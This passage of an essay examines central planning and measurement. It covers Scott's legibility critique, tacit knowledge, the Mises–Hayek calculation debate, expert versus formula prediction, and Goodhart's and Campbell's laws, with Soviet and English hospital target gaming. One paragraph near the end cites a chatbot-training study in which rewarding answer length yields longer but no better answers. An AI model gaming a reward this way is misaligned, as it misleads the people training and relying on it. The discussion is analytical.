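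Seabright reported that nobody he told this story to expected it to end well. He called this a narrative bias: people enjoy hearing about textbook knowledge failing, though they forget the bias when their children fall ill or they board an aeroplane. He thought it had misled Scott into telling two stories as one. Seabright accepted the story in which officials ruined things because they mistook visual neatness for good order. The other, which Scott mostly hinted at, was that all plans based on simplification are bound to fail. Seabright thought it absurd to list modern scientific farming alongside Soviet collectivisation, and complained that Scott admitted the achievements of such projects in a careful aside and then went back to lamenting the projects.

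One vineyard proves very little, and Seabright picked it because it succeeded. The Guiberts were also spending their own money and could taste the result every year. Seabright's more useful point is that calling a scheme a "failure" may mean only that it disappointed its keenest supporters, as nearly all schemes do, or that people would have been better off without it. Collectivisation clearly failed in the stronger sense. German forestry probably didn't, since it kept producing timber, and Seabright found Scott "infuriatingly" coy about whether Germany would have done better without it.

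He made a similar point about local practice. Traditional healers discovered an early form of inoculation against smallpox, but they also bled patients with leeches, and in some poor countries people cut umbilical cords with dirty, rusty sickles. He argued that infant mortality fell almost entirely because modern hygiene and public health replaced such customs. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats metis as a rival to science, but a weaker one to a critic who only wants planners to consult the midwife before changing her work.

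#### Standards that nobody had to adopt

Boudreaux argued in Cato Unbound that standardisation offers more than the convenience of a shared road number or identity number. When people far apart can describe things in the same terms, they can specialise, invest in machinery, spread their risks and combine ideas that would otherwise have stayed separate. He also noted that medieval rulers knew very little about their subjects. He asked others who, like him, want a weaker state why freedom and prosperity did not arrive centuries earlier if a ruler's ignorance protects freedom.

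Timothy Lee, another contributor to the exchange, replied that Scott's states had compelled people to accept standards, including surnames and property boundaries. He offered the Internet as a counterexample. Every connected computer needs an address in a standard form, but people joined because they wanted to, and the technical standards they use today beat rivals in the 1980s and 1990s. When a standard discards something that matters to its users, a competitor can offer a better one. Boudreaux called this distinction between compulsory and voluntary standards crucial.

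Scott agreed that coercion mattered most, but thought it came in degrees. His example of weak coercion was language, since academies try to control how people speak and mostly fail. His example of strong coercion was the Dutch in Batavia, now Jakarta, who decided that certain residents were "Chinese", though those residents did not describe themselves that way. The Dutch gave them separate courts, schools and police, and after about sixty years the label had become a real identity.

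Lee's example, the Internet, is also less voluntary than it looks. The United States government paid for its early development, and a business that refuses its standards today cuts itself off from most of its customers. A standard can become harder to refuse as more people adopt it, even if nobody is forced to use it.

#### The Green Revolution

From the 1960s, farmers in much of Asia and Latin America switched to new kinds of wheat and rice that produced far more grain when they had enough fertiliser and water. In *Two Blades of Grass*, Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) estimated the effect by comparing places that stood to benefit from the new varieties at different times and to different degrees. They found that the varieties raised yields by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010. They also estimated that a ten-year delay in the varieties' arrival would have cut income per head in the developing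 world in 2010 by 17 per cent and, because higher yields slowed population growth, added 223 million people to the population.

Yields and incomes don't reflect every loss, just as the foresters' accounts didn't. They don't show the falling water table in the Indian Punjab, for example, or the local varieties that farmers stopped growing. Such losses seem unlikely to cancel a gain of this size, but a reader of Scott would want them counted.

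People disagree about whether the Green Revolution was top-down. It looks like central planning. Scientists bred the key varieties at a few research centres, mainly in Mexico and the Philippines, with money from American foundations, and governments then subsidised fertiliser, built irrigation and supported grain prices. Defenders point out that farmers could usually try the new seed in one field, compare it with the old seed at harvest and go back if it disappointed. National breeders also crossed the new plants with local ones. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, farmers largely ignored the early varieties, which came from elsewhere and suited neither the local crops nor the conditions.

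Both descriptions are accurate, because one concerns the design of the seed and the other its adoption. In South Korea the state controlled adoption as well. During the 1970s officials pressed farmers to plant a high-yielding rice called Tongil, and sometimes destroyed seedbeds of older kinds. Tongil helped make the country self-sufficient in rice for a few years. In 1978, when it covered about three quarters of the paddy fields, disease damaged the crop. Tongil also tolerated cold badly, and a cold summer in 1980 helped cut the national harvest by about a third. Farmers soon abandoned it. By then Korea could buy rice abroad, so nobody starved.

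#### Smallpox

The campaign to eradicate smallpox may be the most ambitious and successful central plan ever attempted. By common estimates, the disease killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization intensified its campaign in 1967, and the last person to catch smallpox naturally fell ill in Somalia in 1977.

The planners at first relied on mass vaccination, aiming to reach at least 80 per cent of the population, but they later changed their method. In late 1966 a team in eastern Nigeria that was short of vaccine looked for people who already had smallpox and vaccinated those around them. The disease disappeared from the region within months, although fewer than half the people there had been vaccinated. Other countries took up the method. The campaign then depended less on the number of vaccinations and more on the number of new cases, which was what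 everybody wanted to reduce.

Finding smallpox cases took local knowledge. Searchers took a picture of a child with the rash to markets and schools and asked whether people had seen anyone with one like it. Later they offered rewards for reports. In India, house-to-house searches in 1973 found thousands of cases that official reports had missed.

In the last years of the smallpox campaign in South Asia, some teams held people down and vaccinated them against their will. Authoritarian states also did well against the disease. The Soviet Union, which had eliminated smallpox at home in the 1930s, proposed global eradication in 1958 and donated huge quantities of vaccine. China eliminated it in the early 1960s, around the time of the famine and under the same government. Unchecked power and a central plan are evidently not enough to cause a disaster.

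### What separated the successes from the failures

Four differences seem to matter: whether planners tried the scheme on a small scale first, how quickly they learned of mistakes, whether people could refuse, and whether what they were trying to control stayed the same while they worked.

Small trials preceded both the new seeds and the search-and-contain method against smallpox. Stalin's government, by contrast, collectivised most of the countryside within a few years. But a trial can only show effects that appear while it is running. A German forester who planted one experimental acre of spruce would still have had to wait a century to see the second crop grow poorly.

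Fast feedback helps only if it reaches someone who will act on it. Rice farmers saw their results in one season and decided for themselves what to plant next. Soviet and Chinese villagers also learned of the harm within months, but they had no say over the quota, and the people who set it refused to listen.

Freedom to refuse therefore looks like the most important of the four, at least for preventing mass death. It protects the person who refuses and gives planners information that anxious officials leave out of their reports. When African farmers ignored unsuitable seed, they lost little and breeders had reason to try again. Korean farmers who disliked Tongil often had to plant it anyway, so the area planted overstated how well it suited them. But one person's refusal can endanger others. A family that hid a smallpox case could restart an outbreak, which is why some officials thought force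 was justified.

Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate because it was a stable target. The virus infected no animals that could pass it back to people, nearly every case showed on the skin, and the same vaccine worked throughout. Harvests are less stable, since weather varies and pests adapt to new crops. Yet the Green Revolution succeeded because breeders kept replacing varieties as they failed. Planners can apparently cope with a changing target if they learn quickly and other people can refuse to go along with their mistakes. The Chinese grain planners also faced a changing target, but they had neither advantage.

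All of this evidence comes from cases chosen because their outcomes were already known. Scott chose failures and his critics chose successes. Suppose that 160 of 200 large government schemes depend heavily on central measurement, and that 16 of those 160 end in disaster, as do 4 of the other 40. An author who studies only the 16 will find heavy reliance on central measurement every time and may well conclude that it causes disasters, although the rate is one in ten with or without it. Someone who studies only the successes can just as easily make the opposite mistake.

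The study of China is less exposed to this problem, because Meng and colleagues compared badly hit provinces with others that suffered less, and famine years with ordinary ones. They also note that over 60 per cent of the twentieth century's roughly 70 million famine deaths occurred in centrally planned economies. This count is broader than a handful of stories, but it can't separate the effects of central calculation from those of unchecked power, because those economies had both. To separate them, historians would need to start with a list of schemes chosen without regard to results, such as every rural resettlement scheme that governments began in a given decade, and then find out how each one ended.

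## What knowledge do measurements and written rules leave out?

In most of the failed schemes, somebody knew what the planners had left out. Chinese village leaders knew how much grain was in the store, and Tanzanian farmers knew the fields that the government moved them away from. A longer reporting form could have captured the amount of grain, if village leaders had been able to report honestly, but perhaps not everything a farmer knows about a field.

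Critics of planning argue that no form could be long enough. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People know things that they have not stated, and some of these they cannot state.
2. Some of this knowledge matters for running a farm, a factory or an economy.
3. A central office can use only what people state and send to it in time.
4. The office will therefore decide badly unless it leaves some decisions to the people who have the knowledge.

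Philosophers have mostly argued about what people can state, and economists about what a central office can use.

### Skills that people cannot put into words

In a 1945 lecture, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued against the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting a rule and then following it. Suppose a good chess player had to choose the right rule before every move. A rule can be chosen well or badly, so the player would need a second rule for choosing the first, a third for choosing the second, and so on, and would never move a piece. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that certain statements are true.

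His argument shows that people can't get all their skill from consulting rules, but it leaves open whether someone could write rules that match that skill. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by following instructions that engineers had written.

Some philosophers reject Ryle's conclusion too. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows a fact, namely that a certain way of moving is a way to ride. But they added that the rider grasps this fact in a practical way, which someone who merely reads it does not. So even if they are right, a planner could not collect the skill by asking riders to write the fact down.

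Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell, and his first example was faces. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts his observation that people can pick out a familiar face among a million, usually without being able to say how. The police partly got round this with a kit of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines from which a witness could build a likeness. The witness still needed tacit knowledge to recognise the right nose, but the kit put much of that knowledge on paper for officers to use. How much people can tell therefore depends partly on the tools they have.

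Polanyi also gave a rule for staying upright on a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers towards the fall. The sharpness of the curve must be proportional to the angle of lean divided by the square of the speed, so at twice the speed, the same lean needs a curve only a quarter as sharp. An engineer could use this rule to build a bicycle that balances itself, but cyclists keep their balance without calculating anything.

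The sociologist Harry Collins thought that people used the term "tacit knowledge" for three different things, which he called relational, somatic and collective.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could state but haven't, because they are keeping it secret, take it for granted or don't realise that anyone needs it. Collins found an example in the early 1970s among British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded from published articles alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Certain electrical leads had to be short, for example, which is easy to write down once somebody notices it, but some builders had made theirs short without realising that it mattered.

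Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge that depends on the body, such as how to ride a bicycle. People can sometimes write it down in a form that a machine can use but a beginner can't, as with Polanyi's rule for balancing a bicycle.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Someone cycling through a busy town has to know whether a driver's glance means "go ahead" or "I haven't seen you", and the answer differs between towns and changes over the years. Collins thought people could learn this only by living among those who share it. He did not expect anyone to make it explicit in the foreseeable future, though he did not prove that doing so is impossible. An official could write down this year's customs, but would have difficulty applying the list to a situation it doesn't mention and noticing when local people had stopped following it.

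Knowledge may be tacit only because nobody thought to mention it, as with the length of the laser's leads. A critic who shows that some knowledge is tacit therefore hasn't yet shown that a planner can't have it.

### The calculation debate

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not run an economy rationally even if its officials knew exactly what people wanted.

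Officials can easily see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800. But to choose the least wasteful way of making the wine, they have to compare different mixtures of labour, iron and coal, which requires a common unit. Market economies use money prices. Mises held that iron and coal have meaningful prices only because separate owners buy and sell them, so they would have none if the state owned all the iron and coal. Officials deciding whether to build a railway could then list the coal it would save and the steel it would use, but they could not work out whether the coal was worth more than the steel.

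Some socialists proposed counting hours of labour instead. Mises replied with an example of two products that each take ten hours to make. Product P takes eight hours of work and two units of a raw material, each of which takes an hour to produce. Product Q takes nine hours of work and one unit of the same material. The two products are equal in labour hours, but P uses twice as much of a material that may be scarce.

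Mises argued that planners would be unable to calculate, whereas Scott argued that they trusted their calculations too much. But Mises also saw that prices leave things out. Someone calculating whether a waterworks will be profitable can't include the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, except through lost tourist traffic. Mises thought this did little harm, because people can look at the profit and then decide directly how much the waterfall matters to them. This is a sensible way to use an incomplete measure, provided that whoever makes the decision is allowed to consider what the measure leaves out.

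When the Polish economist Oskar Lange answered Mises in the 1930s, economists had already shown that simultaneous equations could describe a balanced socialist economy, and critics had objected that no office could solve thousands of them. Lange's planning board would avoid solving them by announcing a price for each good, telling factory managers to treat the price as fixed, and watching for shortages.

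Suppose the board sets the price of steel at 10. Factories order 120 tonnes and the mills offer 100, so the board raises the price to 12. Factories then order 108 tonnes and the mills offer 112, so the board lowers the price a little. The board keeps adjusting the price until orders and offers match. Almost thirty years later, Lange thought even this method was old-fashioned, because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He accepted, though, that some problems might be too complex for any computer.

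#### Hayek's reply

In 1945 Hayek argued that no single mind ever has all the information relevant to planning, though he granted that if planners had it, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) divides his argument into five conditions. The data are spread among many people. Much of what these people know concerns particular places and moments and is often tacit. Circumstances keep changing, so a planner has to react quickly as well as collect information. Prices allow people who know little about the whole economy to make compatible decisions. Prices can do this only with suitable institutions, including competition and property rights.

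Hayek gave the example of a shipper who makes a living by filling empty space on tramp steamers, which are cargo ships with no fixed route. A statistician can add up all the empty space in a country's ships, but only by lumping together space that differs in place, date and quality. The total may be accurate but still useless to a merchant who wants to send forty tonnes from Lisbon on Thursday. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

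That man knows little about the rest of the economy, however, and Hayek thought prices supplied the information he lacked. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises and people all over the world use less of it, though hardly any of them need to know what happened.

In Hayek's view, a measure can be useful even if it leaves things out. The price of tin is one number that leaves out almost everything about tin, but it was useful because the people who saw it could combine it with what they knew about their own factories and then decide for themselves.

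DeLong thought that Scott had largely repeated Hayek's case without recognising it. He also quoted another of Hayek's essays, which called a planner with a complete inventory of the materials and equipment available to a single plant "a somewhat comic fiction". That remark has held up less well than the rest of Hayek's case, because a large retailer can now track the stock in thousands of shops almost item by item.

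Economists still disagree about who won the socialist calculation debate. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, describe two rival histories. In the older one, the Austrians first said that socialist calculation was impossible, then retreated to saying that there were too many equations, and Lange showed that nobody had to solve them on paper. In the newer one, Lange missed the point, because he explained how to balance an unchanging economy while Mises and Hayek were asking how people adjust to constant change. On that view, planners cannot even set up the equations. Cottrell and Cockshott reject both histories and argue that computing power does matter, and that by 1993 the West had machines good enough to plan an economy by labour time.

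### What faster computers can and cannot fix

The disagreement involves three separate obstacles: the calculation may be too large, the information may arrive too late, and people may be unable to state what they know.

In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012) estimated how much computation central planning would take. He assumed that planners want the best possible plan and that each factory's output rises in proportion to its inputs. For a plan with n quantities to choose and m constraints, the best general methods guarantee an answer within a number of steps proportional to (m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε), where ε is the error the planners will accept. Because of the logarithm, accepting a rougher plan saves very little time. If the number of constraints grows in proportion to n, the work grows as n^3.5, so a plan 1,000 times larger takes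 about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet Union had around 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously supposed that a computer could plan the quantities of all of them in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so planners have to treat the same coat in different places as different goods. With only 1,000 locations, there are 12 billion quantities to plan, and the calculation takes 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years.

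This obstacle shrinks as computers improve. If speeds had doubled every two years since 2012, the thousand-year calculation would now take about eight years. Planners could also settle for less detail, or find shortcuts that suit real economies, since the formula gives only an upper limit for problems of this type. Shalizi doubted that they would find many shortcuts, because nearly everything in an economy competes for the same labour. He also pointed out that many real costs don't rise in proportion to output. For example, a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk has a large fixed cost however little the plane carries. Nobody has a fast general method for planning with such costs.

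Better communications have removed much of the delay in reporting information. The Chinese government set grain quotas from harvest figures that were usually two years old, whereas a shop's till can now report a sale within seconds. But the till records only what someone has decided it should record. If a regular customer mentions that the local factory is about to close, the shopkeeper learns something important about next month's sales that the till doesn't capture. A village leader may also have good reason to send a false figure, and sending it faster doesn't make it accurate. Shalizi knew of no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie to planners.

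Faster computers alone don't capture knowledge that people can't put into words, because nobody can type it in. Whether a machine could learn it from examples is a separate question.

Shalizi raised a further difficulty that is only partly about knowledge. A computer can't calculate the best plan until somebody specifies how many towels are worth giving up for one more nappy, and the same for every other pair of goods. No official or dictator has real preferences about millions of products. Citizens could vote on a summary of the trade-offs, but officials would then fill in the details according to their own values. Markets settle these trade-offs without anyone specifying them, but they also do it badly, because they count a person's needs only as far as that person can pay.

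#### A simulated contest

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) simulates artificial economies of 150 sectors and 140 firms, in which a planner competes with two kinds of market. The results seem at first to settle the matter in the planner's favour.

The planner receives an imperfect estimate of what people want and calculates how much every sector must produce, including what the sectors use up in supplying one another. If mines burn a tenth of the coal they dig and people want 90 tonnes, the mines must dig 100. For all the sectors together the equation is x = Ax + d, where d lists what people want, A records how much of each good a sector uses per unit of output, and x lists the outputs to find. The ordinary market runs for ten rounds, in which firms produce more when they expect good margins and prices rise during shortages. The other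 market has smoother prices and extra protection against shortages. The program scores each system on eleven kinds of harm, including unmet needs, inequality, corruption and damage to the environment.

| Average harm (lower is better) | Planner | Ordinary market | Improved market |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Five further economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |

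The planner won in all fifteen economies, no matter how the program weighted the harms. In an invented fuel crisis, the planner left about 8 per cent of essential demand unmet, compared with 78 per cent in the ordinary market. A search found no conditions under which the planner lost, but it took only eighteen steps in each of five types of economy.

Fernández Salguero warns against taking this as evidence that planning is better. The program randomly assigns 140 firms to 150 sectors and never lets a firm move into an empty one. In a typical economy, 61 sectors (about 41 per cent) have no firm. Only the planner has a special rule for protecting essential goods. The program also sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero.

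The contest's biggest flaw as a test of Hayek's argument is that the planner starts with most of the data. It is given every sector's true capacity and needs, estimates of demand that are only about 3 per cent off, and even an average of the local information that is supposed to be hidden. The contest therefore can't show whether a real planner could obtain the data. At most, it illustrates a point Hayek had already granted, that a planner who had the data would be left with a problem of logic.

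The simulation does not test polycentric planning either, in which several partly independent centres share authority. Its regions supply information but make no decisions.

A computer solved the basic equations for 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second, so some of the arithmetic is easy. This is consistent with Shalizi, who was asking about billions of quantities and about finding the best plan. Finding the best plan is much harder than finding the outputs that meet a fixed list of demands.

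### When a formula does better than an expert

Hayek's argument assumes that people on the spot have useful knowledge. But they may be wrong, and much evidence suggests that experts often know less than they think.

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of making predictions, such as whether a prisoner would break parole or how a student would do at college. Grove and Meehl define both in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, people think a case over informally, sometimes with colleagues, while in the mechanical method they put the facts into a fixed procedure such as an equation. Meehl's book covered about twenty studies, and in nearly all of them the equation did at least as well as the expert.

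*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of many studies that predicted health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions, made by formula or fixed rule, were on average about 10 per cent more accurate than clinical predictions, made by human judgement. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method was substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and the clinical method in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two methods were about equally accurate. The mechanical method kept its advantage when the judges were experienced, and clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview.

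People sometimes overstate this result. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* repeats a summary in which clinicians did better in no more than 5 per cent of 136 studies. The published range is slightly more favourable to clinicians, and with a typical margin of 10 per cent, they were still right in many individual cases.

A later analysis of 67 pooled studies also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate than the judgement of mental health practitioners, by 13 per cent in the most strictly chosen studies. The difference was larger in hiring, where predictions correlated with later job performance at 0.28 when managers combined the evidence in their heads and 0.44 when they used a formula.

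Equations can be more accurate than experts, partly because people are inconsistent. An equation gives the same answer to the same facts every time, while a tired or distracted expert may not. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted simple equations to the past judgements of 29 clinicians who had diagnosed patients from test scores. In most cases, the equation was more accurate than the clinician it imitated. If these clinicians had useful unstated insight that the equation missed, their inconsistency outweighed it.

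These findings are a serious problem for anyone who trusts practical judgement simply because it is practical. The interview result is especially hard for them to explain, because a clinician who has met the patient has the kind of first-hand knowledge they trust.

But the studies compare ways of combining information, and somebody has to supply the information before a formula can combine it. Grove and Meehl count an interviewer's ratings among the facts that can go into an equation. A nurse who can't say why a patient looks ill can still record "looks ill: 4 out of 5", which a formula can weigh along with the patient's temperature. The evidence on hiring supports this division of work, since people turned out to be good at gathering information and worse at combining it. In the 1950s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman designed an Israeli army interview in which interviewers scored recruits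 separately on six traits. At the end they closed their eyes, imagined the recruit as a soldier and gave one intuitive score. That score predicted performance about as well as the sum of the other six, and both did better than the free-form interviews the army had used before.

The studies also cover only questions that suit a formula, where somebody had already chosen an outcome, recorded it for many similar cases and decided which facts to consider. Meehl recognised that formulas can fail outside those limits. A formula may correctly predict, week after week, that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. He also warned that experts find such exceptions too often, and that their predictions get worse if they overrule the formula whenever they feel like it.

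### When to trust judgement that nobody can explain

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in human judgement. Gary Klein, another psychologist, studied firefighters and others who made good decisions quickly but couldn't explain how. Their 2009 article on what they agreed about gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition.

The expert's environment has to be regular, meaning that what the expert can observe is reliably connected with what happens next. The connection need not be certain, since a good poker player can learn the odds even though the game involves a lot of luck. The expert must also have had a long time to learn these regularities, with quick, clear feedback.

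Klein's firefighters met both conditions reasonably well. So did the nurses in a study of newborn intensive care, who could often tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first they could not say how. Researchers questioned them in detail about particular babies and drew up a list of signs, some of which were not in the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. The nurses' intuition was therefore real knowledge, and the researchers got a good part of it into writing.

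People who pick individual shares or forecast politics decades ahead don't meet the conditions, because what they predict is too irregular, but their experience still makes them confident. Feedback can also mislead. In the early twentieth century, one physician often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, which gave them the disease and made his hunches seem accurate to him.

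Kahneman and Klein agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the expert is right. This applies to planners as much as to the people they overrule. A German forester never saw his second crop of spruce, so his feeling that the soil would hold up deserved little weight, however long he had worked in forests. A Tanzanian farmer with twenty harvests on the same land had twenty rounds of feedback about what grew there, so his judgement about that land deserved a good deal of weight, even if he could not explain it. His judgement deserved less weight on the unfamiliar land beside the road, which is one reason moving him did so much harm. It deserved hardly any on questions where he had never had feedback, such as how the price of cotton would change over ten years.

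The two conditions apply to predictions and other difficult judgements, not to things that people can see. A village leader did not need years of practice to know that the grain store was empty, and a planner who dismissed the leader's report as anecdote would have been misusing Meehl's findings.

We can usually check an expert's judgement even when it is hard to explain. Someone can ask the nurse to write down which babies worry her before the blood tests come back, and count how often she is right. If she does better than the existing checklist, the hospital has reason to act on her concern while it tries to find out what she has noticed. If she does no better after several hundred babies, her confidence probably doesn't reflect any extra knowledge. This check only works if the outcome arrives soon enough to be counted and the expert can't cause it herself.

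## Why does a measure fail once it becomes a target?

A measure can fail even if the planner knew all the facts when choosing it, because people change what they do once the measure affects them. Collecting more information beforehand does not solve this problem.

The officials behind the French door and window tax, for example, were right that larger houses tended to have more openings. Suppose that houses typically had one opening for every 10 square metres. An assessor who counted ten openings could infer a house of about 100 square metres and would usually be right. If the owner then bricked up four windows to reduce the tax, the next assessor would infer 60 square metres. The house would be the same size, but because of the tax, the number of openings would no longer be a reliable guide to it.

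Scott noted in Cato Unbound that the treasury could make up the lost revenue by raising the tax on each opening. That would give owners a stronger reason to brick up the rest, and officials who looked only at revenue would not notice that their measure had stopped working. Britain also taxed windows, from 1696 to 1851. For part of the eighteenth century the tax began at ten windows, and suspiciously many houses had exactly nine.

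### Soviet output plans

In the best-known story about Soviet targets, a nail factory made tiny, useless nails when Moscow set its target by number, and a few enormous ones when Moscow switched to weight. Contributors to Skeptics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, found a cartoon of the story in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*. In it, a worker asks who needs the single gigantic nail hanging from cranes, and the manager replies that it doesn't matter because they have fulfilled the plan. Newsweek reported in 1957 that such a factory existed on the Volga, but nobody seems to have found firm evidence of it. The same contributors found a better example in a book on Soviet planning, which describes a chemical equipment factory that avoided switching to superior models because they were lighter and its plan was set in units of weight.

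Harrison (2009) explains in *Forging Success* that most Soviet industrial targets were set in rubles at fixed prices rather than in item counts or weights, although farms and forestry had quotas by weight or volume. He used Communist Party and court archives to study managers who lied about meeting the plan.

On 31 August 1943 the director of a tank factory in Cheliabinsk, in the Urals, reported that the factory had met its August plan in full, but it didn't finish August's output until 15 September. On 2 October he reported September's plan as 100.3 per cent complete, though that work took until mid-October. The minister awarded the factory third prize in a national competition. Its workers, who knew the reports were false, were indignant.

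Those tanks were late, but they existed. In the last days of December 1960, officials in the same city accepted 36 blocks of flats as finished although they lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roof. In 1958, farms in a district north of Moscow had too few dairy products to fill their state quota, so they sent people to buy some, including butter, from shops in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms then sold these to the state at a loss. As a result, the state counted the same products twice and shoppers had less to buy.

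Where investigators recorded the size of a lie, the median was 16 per cent of the plan in the party's files and 22 per cent in the court files. A typical lie was probably much smaller, because investigators seldom bothered with small ones, so the files can't show how much Soviet output was fictitious. They do show that few people objected because local party officials, who were best placed to check the reports, often helped to falsify them. These officials did so because they too won promotion when their district met its plan.

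Harrison doesn't conclude that the targets were useless. In his model, each extra unit of real output takes a manager more effort than the last, and each extra invented unit carries more risk. The manager mixes the two so that the next real unit would be as burdensome as the next invented one. Suppose the burden of lying rises four times as steeply as the burden of producing. Under a plan of 100, the manager then produces 80 real units and invents 20. If the ministry raises the plan to 120, the manager produces 96 and invents 24. The report now overstates output by four more units than before, but the country also has 16 more units of real goods.

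### Hospital targets in England

From 2001 the British government published an annual rating of zero to three stars for every health organisation in England, based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers of organisations that did badly could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) called this "targets and terror" and compared it with the Soviet system.

The reported results were impressive. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. Since 1996, ambulance services had had a target of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some managed only 40 per cent before the star ratings were introduced, but once the target counted towards the ratings, even the worst came close to 70 per cent.

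Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings. Their health services and England's were very similar except in how governments ran them, according to LSE's *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services*, a summary of Bevan's research. In March 2003 almost nobody in England had officially waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

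Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of gaming. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. At one service, the recorded times spiked at eight minutes, with very few just after. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours. Others met a target for finding patients a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. At one major hospital, managers met the target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

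Emergency waiting times seem to have improved, but by less than hospitals reported. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that they dealt with 96 per cent of emergency patients within four hours, while only 77 per cent of patients in a survey said so. But the survey figure had risen from 69 per cent two years earlier, and although patients may misjudge how long they waited, they had no stake in the hospitals' star ratings. Bevan and Hood declined to estimate how much of the reported improvement was real, because nobody had systematically checked the hospitals' figures, and they suspected that ministers preferred to leave them unchecked.

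Soviet managers also kept output only slightly above target, which a government may mistake for honest effort. Planners based next year's target on this year's output, so a manager who did too well would face an impossible plan. Bevan and Hood quote a description of the result: "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125". If the target is fixed instead, an organisation that already exceeds it can let its performance slip without penalty.

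### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated his law in 1975, while writing about monetary policy: a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. For example, a government may notice that prices rise when people hold more money in a certain kind of bank account, and then restrict those accounts. If banks and customers move the money into another kind of account, the amount in the restricted accounts no longer predicts prices. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) opens with the best-known version, which is more sweeping: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's "tend to" is safer, since English waiting times kept some of their value as a measure after they became a target.

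Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed around the same time, holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. His example was school tests. They can show what pupils have learned under ordinary teaching, but once high scores become the aim, the tests become less informative and teaching gets worse. The law therefore covers harm to the activity as well as to the number. An ambulance service that rewrites its response times makes the number inaccurate, while the hospital that cancelled follow-up appointments harmed its patients even if its waiting figures were accurate.

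David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways in which Goodhart's law operates, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises.

*Regressional Goodhart* happens because a measure and a goal are imperfectly related. If a basketball coach picks players by height alone, the tallest applicant is unlikely to be the best player, even though nobody has cheated. The coach still does better than by picking at random. But selecting for high scores also favors people whose scores happen to overstate their ability, so the coach should expect some disappointment and allow for it.

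How much a high score overstates performance on the goal depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* models a measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. If both follow a bell curve with the same spread, someone who scores 30 points above average on the measure will be, on average, about 15 points above average on the goal, and the highest scorer is still expected to do best on the goal. But if huge errors are more common than huge achievements, the highest scores will consist mostly of error. Among them, a higher score can even go with a worse result. For example, if one of a thousand hospitals accidentally leaves out all its deaths, it will top a ranking by survival, whatever its actual survival rate.

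*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when selection pushes a measure beyond the range where its relationship to the goal holds. Extra height helps ordinary athletes in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.

*Causal Goodhart* occurs when people change a measure that does not itself produce the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of chatbot training, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but a developer who rewards length may get longer answers that are no better.

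*Adversarial Goodhart* occurs when someone manipulates the measure on purpose. Bevan and Hood discuss Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. An official inquiry recommended a statistical method that, when applied to the historical data, would have identified him by 1988. But Shipman seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion. If he had known the threshold for an alarm, he would probably have stayed below it. A test on old data can't reveal this weakness, because Shipman produced those data without knowing that anyone would use them to look for murderers.

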